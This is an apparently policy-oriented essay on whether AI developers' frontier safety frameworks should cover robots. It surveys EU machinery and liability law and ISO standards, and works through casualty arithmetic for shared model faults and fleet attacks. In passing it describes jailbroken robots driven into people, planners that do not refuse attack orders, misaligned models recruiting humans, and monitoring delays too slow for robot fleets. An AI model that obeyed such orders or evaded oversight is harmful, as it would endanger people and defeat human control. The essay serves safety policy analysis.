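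If a company promised in its safety framework to test models on robots, the state could hold it to that promise, which is a clear advantage of a compliance document. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework. These obligations may be one reason companies prefer to describe robot tests in research posts.

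### What robot rules require

Rules for robots regulate them as machines. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer must identify a machine's hazards, remove them where possible, protect people from the rest, and keep technical records to prove it has done so. It may put the CE mark on the machine and sell it in the EU only after completing these steps. Importers and distributors have lesser duties to check this work.

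The regulation has specific rules for machine learning. If a machine has "self-evolving behaviour", its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. In its risk assessment, the manufacturer must include hazards it can foresee from how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. An independent body must also examine any self-evolving software that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine.

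It is debatable how much of this applies to a robot that runs a frontier model. Most such models don't learn while they work, because their weights stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. One could argue that they therefore aren't self-evolving, or that any behaviour learned from data counts as self-evolving. And if a separate, conventional controller handles emergency stops, the frontier model performs no safety function, so the requirement for an independent examination would not apply to it.

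Engineers usually use this kind of separation to make an unpredictable program acceptable. The regulation requires an emergency stop that overrides other commands, and it generally requires that a supervisor be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. In the warehouse accident, the supervisor's command should never have depended on the planner to carry it out. Machinery law addresses that part of the problem better than any of the five frameworks.

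Technical standards add engineering detail to the legal requirements. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though customers and insurers often insist on them. A manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

| Rule | Status | Who has the main duty | What it requires of a learned controller |
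|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer, or anyone who substantially modifies the machine | Keep within the defined task and space; independent examination if self-evolving software performs a safety function |
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Part 1: the robot's manufacturer; Part 2: the company that installs it | No special test; safety functions have to work whatever the controller does |
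| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014, with a revision in progress | The manufacturer of a personal care robot | Reduce the risk of harm from wrong autonomous decisions |
| ISO 25785-1 | Draft | The manufacturer of an industrial robot that has to balance | Concentrates on stability and falls rather than the model's judgement |

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots such as factory arms. The installer has to assess the whole application, including the tool on the end of the arm and the object it carries, because a robot that is safe with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife. This works well for an arm that welds the same car door all day, but it is much harder for a general-purpose robot, because the owner can ask for a new task every hour and nobody can list every object in advance. A separate standard, ISO 3691-4, covers driverless forklifts and focuses on detecting people and stopping in time.

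ISO 13482 applies to robots that help people in daily life, such as a mobile servant robot in a home. It comes closest to addressing a model's judgement, because it treats a wrong decision by the robot as a hazard in itself. But ISO published it in 2014, long before anyone could put a general language model in a servant robot. It has no method for estimating how often such a model will make wrong decisions across tasks the manufacturer did not anticipate. The ASIMOV benchmarks could supply part of that method.

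A humanoid robot that has to balance falls over when its power is cut, perhaps onto someone nearby. Most machine safety assumes that cutting the power makes a machine safe, so ISO 25785-1 has to define a safe stop for a machine that must keep moving to stay upright. Having the robot sit down first might work in an empty aisle, but there may not be enough time or space for that in a crowded one. Until ISO finishes the standard, manufacturers have to make their own case that the robot is safe or keep people away from it.

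### When a supplier's update changes everyone's robots

All of these robot rules assume that one company is responsible for how a machine behaves. That assumption holds less well when a model supplier can change the behavior without touching the machine. Suppose 40 manufacturers use the same planner through an API, and each has 500 robots at work, or 20,000 in total. The supplier releases an update that lets the robots finish tasks faster, partly by taking shorter routes past people, while every robot stays within its speed and force limits.

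Suppose also that the update raises the rate of serious injury from one per million hours of robot operation to one per 100,000. If each robot works 16 hours a day, the expected number of injuries in three weeks is:

20,000 robots × 16 hours × 21 days ÷ 100,000 hours per injury ≈ 67

Under the old version, the same calculation gives about seven. The total is now above California's figure of 50 people, but the injuries are spread over three weeks and many sites, so it would be hard to call them a single incident. Each manufacturer would see fewer than two injuries on average, which it could easily attribute to bad luck. Only the supplier could notice the pattern, and it would need the manufacturers to report the accidents.

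It is unclear how the Machinery Regulation applies to the supplier. The supplier isn't the robots' manufacturer, and the planner isn't a safety component unless the supplier sells it to perform a safety function. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification", whether physical or digital, becomes a new manufacturer. A change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan or foresee it and it creates a risk serious enough to need new protective measures of particular kinds. A manufacturer that accepts automatic updates has arguably foreseen them. If it has not, the supplier might become the legal manufacturer of 40 kinds of robot it has never seen, which few people would consider workable.

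Neither the model's supplier nor the robot manufacturers can test the update properly, because the supplier doesn't know the robots and the manufacturers can't inspect the model. A manufacturer could insist on a fixed version and replay old tasks in simulation before accepting a new one, but suppliers eventually retire old versions. SB 53 requires the supplier to publish a new report only if it has substantially modified the model, and an update that changes how close robots pass to people might not count as a substantial modification.

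The EU code is more useful after someone has been hurt. The supplier would have to report each serious injury that it learned its model had contributed to, and could group similar incidents in one report. A regulator could then notice a problem that the 40 manufacturers had missed. But the code doesn't require the supplier to warn manufacturers about changes in the model's behaviour before releasing an update.

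### The case that liability law already covers this

A lawyer could fairly reply that no gap exists, because an injured worker can sue. The strongest support for this argument is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. If a defective component made the robot defective, the makers of both the component and the robot can be liable. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects introduced by later updates that were within their control.

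That description fits the faulty planner update well. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The supplier would therefore have a financial reason to test updates on robots, even though no framework requires it to.

American law is less settled. States have traditionally applied strict product liability to physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, which suggests that AI models are not exempt. Victims can also sue for negligence. RAISE leaves these remedies in place, but it gives victims no new right to sue and lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused the harm. The law also requires employers to protect workers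 from recognised hazards, including dangerous robots.

This reply is convincing for ordinary injuries. The frameworks are right to leave out a robot that breaks one worker's wrist, because machinery law and liability already cover it and the people who apply them know far more about robots. The reply is also somewhat convincing for the planner update, because 67 injury claims would get any supplier's attention.

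A supplier still has defences under the new directive. It can argue that the fault lay in the robot's design or the manufacturer's instructions, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A supplier may be tempted to use the last argument when even the model's developer cannot fully explain its behaviour. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose warehouse burns down has to rely on its contract, which the supplier probably wrote.

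Liability for defects also works poorly when the model does what its owner wants. If someone buys a thousand robots and orders them to attack, a victim would have to show that a safe model should have refused. That claim is plausible, but the person most clearly to blame is the owner, who may be dead or unable to pay. An accident that killed thousands of people could also cost more than the supplier is worth, and beyond that point the threat of larger claims gives the supplier no further reason to be careful.

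## Deciding whether to add a robot threshold and how to write it

Machinery law and liability poorly cover two dangers: a single model that runs machines for dozens of companies, and an owner who orders a fleet of robots to attack people. A developer could cover both by adding a robot threshold to its framework. But developers reserve these frameworks for extreme harm, so a threshold makes sense only if robots could plausibly cause such harm.

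### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic risk". It uses the term in its ordinary sense, not a legal one, for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Its row on novel chemical and biological weapons gives a rough idea of scale, since it concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A robot failure that killed 5,000 people would therefore be severe by OpenAI's definition but probably not catastrophic by Anthropic's, unless it led to larger harms.

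Meta's first framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), described a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. One benchmark it mentions is the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

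### The case for leaving robots out

The Frontier Model Forum thinks frameworks are most useful for risks where the model makes the harm more likely than existing tools do, the harm would be very large, there is a credible route to it, and it would happen suddenly or be impossible to reverse. Nearly all robot accidents are too small to qualify. The Forum also contrasts frontier AI with aviation, where risk management concentrates on product safety and unintentional failures rather than misuse. A forklift dropping a pallet is much closer to those unintentional failures than to the use of a biological weapon.

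Extra categories also take staff time away from work on biology or hacking, because people have to build the tests, run them on every covered model and argue about the results. In 2025 Meta wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its efforts across many theoretical risks. Anthropic similarly wants to keep its policy focused on its most central measures.

Today's robots are also not very capable. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on designing humanoids, says that physical limits such as stability, power, sensors and onboard computing still largely determine how well these robots perform and how safe they are. Humanoids that fall over on gravel and need charging after a few hours would be of little use as an army. The paper also says that a robot's performance depends on its controllers, safety layers and human supervisors as well as its model, so a threshold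 for the model alone might measure the wrong thing.

Finally, an AI system does not need a body to do great damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robot body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. If a model were capable enough to organise a catastrophe through people and computers, it should already cross the existing thresholds, and robots would add little to the danger. This argument is good for the most capable general models, but it doesn't work for a small vision-language-action (VLA) model, which can do harm only by moving something.

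### The case for including them

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) makes the broadest case that robots need more attention. It cites research showing that robots controlled by language models inherit those models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, so an attacker could make one deliberately run into people or detonate explosives. It also describes accidents involving many machines, such as a swarm that gets stuck in a jam and runs people over while trying to free itself. It argues that policymakers have badly neglected these risks and that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are not enough.

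They also discuss a danger much closer to Anthropic's idea of catastrophe. Owners of capable robots would depend less on human workers, which could concentrate economic and political power and perhaps make a coup easier. A government with obedient robots would not have to rely on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A small group that seized a country this way could destabilise global systems even if no robot malfunctioned.

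However, Perlo and colleagues address their proposals mainly to governments and industry, and focus on robot applications rather than the underlying models. They want mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability and more safety research. Using their work to justify a threshold in a developer's framework also requires arguing that only the model's developer can change the weights that thousands of robots share, or see how customers in different industries use the model.

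A robot arm that passes all its maker's tests could later become dangerous because of a change on someone else's server. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey by researchers at Zhejiang University and several robotics companies, supports this argument. It divides a robot system into four layers: the physical robot, the system software, the decision-making algorithms, and the cloud services and data behind them. The survey traces how faults and attacks spread from one layer to another and cause physical harm.

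Robots also remove a practical obstacle to violence, the need for human help. Someone who wants to carry out a large physical attack today usually needs accomplices, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or call the police. A misaligned model also needs human help at present, because it has to persuade or pay people to act for it.

Supporters and opponents of a robot threshold are mostly talking about different things. Opponents are right about individual accidents, but supporters have the better argument about large fleets of robots that share a model, though most such fleets do not exist yet.

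### OpenAI's five criteria applied to robots

OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category are a fair way to decide whether to add a robot threshold, because OpenAI did not write them with robots in mind. OpenAI credits Meta's first framework as a partial source. Meta also required a "plausible" route to a catastrophic outcome and used almost the same wording for "instantaneous or irremediable". Meta made a scenario that testers can simulate part of its "plausible" requirement, whereas OpenAI has a separate criterion for measurement.

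| Criterion | Accident with one robot | Fault shared by a fleet | Attack ordered by a fleet's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | No route to severe harm | Yes | Yes, if models improve |
| Measurable | Yes, but only for ordinary injuries | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | No | Only in a very large fleet near people | Possible with a smaller fleet |
| Net new | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes, if the robots fail together | Yes |

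A risk is plausible if frontier AI enables an identifiable causal pathway to it, even if the risk is unlikely. For a shared fault, the pathway runs from a bad model update through the robots' software to their motors. For an attack, it runs from the owner's order through a planner model that does not refuse it. Current models would have trouble carrying out such an order, judging by Anthropic's robot dog trials, but they would have much less trouble with machines that already have reliable navigation software.

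Measurement is harder. OpenAI requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and the best-developed robot safety tests don't do that. Jindal and colleagues found gaps on ASIMOV-2.0, such as a difference in performance between text and other kinds of input. They hope closing these gaps will help robots meet industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how reliably they work. At the second of its four levels, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A benchmark score of 93% falls far short of that reliability, and even a perfect score would not show whether a model could coordinate an attack.

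Anthropic's drone experiment, which tested each part of finding and following a person, comes closer to the kind of test OpenAI's criterion calls for. A developer could extend it to many drones in simulation. But no test of a model can measure how many robots will run on it, how heavy they will be or whether people will be nearby, and these matter at least as much as the model's skill. A biological weapons threshold has less of this problem, because one capable model and one determined group could be enough to cause the harm.

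OpenAI uses 2021 as the baseline for judging whether a harm is "net new". Ordinary robot accidents fail that criterion because industrial robots had been killing people for decades by then. A bad software update that disables or misdirects thousands of connected machines also fails, since it could have happened in 2021 without frontier AI. The attack is more plausibly new. In March 2021 the carmaker Genesis flew 3,281 drones in formation over Shanghai, so one organisation could already control thousands of machines along routes planned in advance. But it could not have given them a one-sentence instruction to search a city for particular people and relied on them to plan the search.

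Physical injury easily meets the final criterion because its effects are immediate and often permanent. The exception is a fault that causes a few injuries a day at scattered sites. Each injury is irreversible, but the total grows slowly enough for the supplier to notice and withdraw the update if someone is keeping track of the injuries.

By these criteria, the framework should not cover a robot injuring one person. An attack by a large fleet is a serious candidate for inclusion, and a fault shared by many robots is a borderline one. For both, most of the disagreement is about severity.

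### Severity arithmetic for independent and shared faults

A simple formula gives the expected number of deaths from one event:

expected deaths = fleet size × share of robots that fail together × deaths per failing robot

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, so one million is a realistic size for the largest fleets. The other inputs below are assumptions chosen to show how the formula behaves.

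| Case, with one million robots | Share that fail together (assumed) | Deaths per failing robot (assumed) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults on an average day | One in a million | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shared fault in a tenth of the fleet | 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Shared fault in half the fleet | 50% | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| The same, with people kept well away | 50% | 0.0001 | 50 |

If the faults are independent, about one robot fails dangerously each day and about four people die each year. That is a serious workplace safety problem but not a catastrophe, because the failures are spread out over time. A day with ten or more dangerous failures would come about once every 25,000 years, and even then the most likely number of deaths would be zero.

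Now suppose that the robots share a model and each is as reliable as before, but a tenth of the fleet fails together once every 100,000 days (about 274 years), rather than one robot at a time. The average is still about four deaths a year, but 1,000 people die on a single day. For most of those 274 years, the second fleet would have the better safety record, so anyone who judged the two fleets by their accident statistics would choose the wrong one.

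A thousand deaths is at the UK register's threshold and slightly below OpenAI's "thousands". But OpenAI also counts grave injuries, and industrial accidents usually injure more people than they kill, so this event would probably qualify. If half the fleet failed, the deaths alone would qualify.

Amazon's actual fleet is much safer than the middle rows of the table suggest, because many of its robots carry shelves in areas that people normally stay out of. This puts them closer to the last row. There are already enough robots to cause severe harm, but too few people within their reach. That could change if companies succeed in putting humanoids into shops, hospitals and homes.

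An attack needs far fewer robots, because they would be looking for people instead of bumping into them by chance. If 10,000 robots all obeyed the order to attack and killed one person for every five robots, 2,000 people would die. The one-in-five ratio is a guess, and it might be much too high against police or soldiers.

Developers can also use the formula to find ways to reduce deaths. A supplier can reduce the share of robots that fail together by sending each update to 1% of the fleet first, which would cut the 1,000 deaths to no more than 100 if the fault appeared immediately. Staged releases help less when a fault stays hidden until a particular date or an unusual situation, since the update may have reached every robot by then. Separate controllers that limit speed and force reduce the deaths per failing robot, whatever the model does.

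### Four ways to cover robots

A developer that takes these numbers seriously could add a new risk category, write a scope clause that treats use in a robot as a reason to reassess, adopt a separate robot policy that can stop a release, or leave the matter to product law.

| Option | Would it cover the developer's own VLA? | Would it cover a customer's robot that uses a general model? | Could it stop a release? |
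|---|---|---|---|
| New risk category | Yes, if the VLA is in scope | Yes, if testers include robot tools | Yes, where the developer has committed to that |
| Scope clause | Yes | Only if the developer knows about the use | Yes, if the reassessment finds a severe risk |
| Separate robot policy | Yes | Usually not | Only if the policy gives someone that power |
| Product law | Yes, mainly through the robot's maker | Yes, mainly through the robot's maker | It can keep a robot off the market, but rarely the model |

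A new category would cover robots explicitly. The threshold might describe a model that can direct thousands of commercially available machines to find and injure people without human help. It would apply to a general model before anyone connected it to a robot, and it would require the developer to decide in advance what safeguards the model needs. This option also takes the most work, and the capability would be hard to measure. A developer might spend a year building simulations and still not know whether a high score meant the model was dangerous.

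OpenAI's Research Categories are a halfway option. They commit the company to studying a risk and improving the tests for it, which is roughly what robot attacks need at the moment. But a risk can stay in a Research Category indefinitely, because OpenAI sets no deadline for deciding whether to promote it.

A scope clause would be less demanding than a robot threshold because it requires work only when a robot is involved. It would also fit developers' existing texts. Meta updates its published report on a model when a change materially alters the earlier risk assessment, and one of its examples is a deployment with "more affordances" than before. Anthropic heads the first column of its table "Capability or usage threshold", so it already accepts that how people use a model can matter as much as the model's abilities. OpenAI writes that it adapts its safeguards to each model's operating environment.

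OpenAI also has a good opportunity to add such a clause, since it is already rewriting its framework, most of which Axios dates to 2023. However, a reassessment might cover only the existing risk domains, as Meta's provision on robotics control does. A robot could then pass the reassessment even if it had become very good at hurting people, as long as it was no better at biology or hacking.

A separate robot policy would suit the people who know most about robots. In its job advertisement *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, OpenAI describes work on hazard analyses, safety cases and evidence for future certification, and asks for experience with standards such as ISO 10218 and IEC 61508. These methods can cover injuries such as a crushed hand as well as catastrophes, and they can set numerical limits that a general framework could not. OpenAI has moved a risk out of its framework before. In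 *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it transferred persuasion to other policies, including its rules on political campaigning.

But a robot policy would protect people only if it could delay a product. The advertisement is for someone who enjoys "influencing engineering decisions without direct authority". That is a normal requirement for a safety engineer, but influence is a poor substitute for a veto. A policy for OpenAI's own robots would also do little about another manufacturer that connects a GPT model to a forklift. If the company kept the policy private, outsiders could not tell when it had changed.

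Relying on product law avoids duplicate rules, and lawmakers have already put much of the responsibility on the companies that build the machines. Perlo and colleagues warn that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways, and that careless additions could make robots less safe. But *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks, attacks and defences, reports that there are few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks for humanoids and service robots, and little agreement about how much risk is acceptable in homes and public places. Product law also deals with one machine or one defect at a time, so it is poorly suited to a fault shared by machines from 40 manufacturers.

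The scope clause is the best first step for most developers. It adds almost no burden while robot fleets are small, and developers can adopt it without first settling whether robots could kill thousands of people. A company that sells its own robots also needs a robot policy with a real veto. A full risk category can wait until there are better tests, but a developer should start work on those tests before it needs them.

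### A sample reassessment clause

A clause for a developer's framework might read as follows.

> We will reassess a model before we release a version trained to control machines, before we release an interface for controlling machines, and within 30 days of having good reason to believe that customers use the model to control more than 10,000 machines in total. A machine is any equipment that can move with enough force to kill or gravely injure someone, or that handles materials that could. The reassessment will treat the model and the machines as one system. It will cover our existing thresholds and any other way the system could cause severe harm, including a deliberate attack, a failure to obey a stop command, and one fault that affects many machines. Until our safety committee finds that safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, we will withhold the release or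 restrict the existing use. We will publish the finding and the main reasons for it.

The first two triggers require no new test, because the developer can easily tell when it is about to release a VLA or a robot interface. The developer also doesn't have to settle whether a VLA is a new frontier model or a version of an old one. If Google adopted the clause, it would have to reassess the next Gemini Robotics VLA either way.

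The third trigger's threshold of 10,000 machines comes from the attack example, in which that many were just enough to kill 2,000 people under pessimistic assumptions. A developer with better evidence could choose a different threshold, but it should publish the calculation. A start-up with one robot arm would be far below the threshold. Forty manufacturers with 500 robots each would cross it together, with 20,000 machines.

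To keep count, the developer could ask business customers how many machines they control, if any. It could also look for function names such as "drive_to" or "open_gripper" in the tools customers connect to the model. Neither method is precise, but the developer needs only a rough total.

The reassessment could include a test of how many robots are likely to fail together. Testers would run the model in a thousand simulated workplaces with different layouts, then introduce the same problem in all of them, such as a wrong clock or an unfamiliar kind of safety vest. If 300 of the simulated robots did something dangerous, the developer could use 30% in the severity formula as a first estimate of the share of robots that would fail together. The robot's manufacturer would have to estimate the deaths per failing robot, because it knows the machine's weight and speed.

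### How the clause could fail

The most obvious weakness is that a developer cannot count the machines running its open weights. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own robots sends no requests to the developer and may never tell it about them. The clause would cover the original release only if the developer had trained the model to control machines. If a robot company did that training itself, as many do, the first two triggers would miss it, and the third probably would too.

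The simulations could also miss the faults that matter. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, describes robots that act confidently on a wrong picture of the world while all their software appears to be working. In one of his examples, a warehouse robot travels at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared and keeps a safety margin of 0.2 metres:

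stopping distance = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

Something is blocking the robot's view, and only 0.8 metres of floor is known to be clear. The robot should slow down or stop, but it keeps driving because its outdated map shows an empty aisle. A filter for harmful instructions doesn't flag "move to the target pallet", and the low-level controller accepts the speed because it uses the same map. A simulation that always gave the robot an accurate map would never reveal the problem, and an update that left thousands of robots with old maps would give them all the same fault.

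Or proposes an independent check, immediately before each movement, of both whether the action is allowed and whether the robot's information is reliable enough for it. He runs a company in this field, so he has an interest in the idea, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. The developer could require this check as a safeguard, although only the robot's maker could install it.

A safety committee might also approve safeguards that work for software but are too slow for robots. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system it built for its research flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An hour may be quick enough to keep a model from escaping a computer network, but a fleet of robotic forklifts could do all its damage in the first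 minute.

Another problem with the third trigger is that it applies after customers have come to depend on the model. If the committee found an unacceptable risk, it would have to restrict a planner that 20,000 machines were using, which might stop warehouses or hospital deliveries. Everyone involved would then have a reason to decide that the risk was acceptable. The developer could make the model easier to restrict by starting the work at 5,000 machines and requiring large customers to keep a second controller ready, so that warehouses could keep running if the model were switched off.
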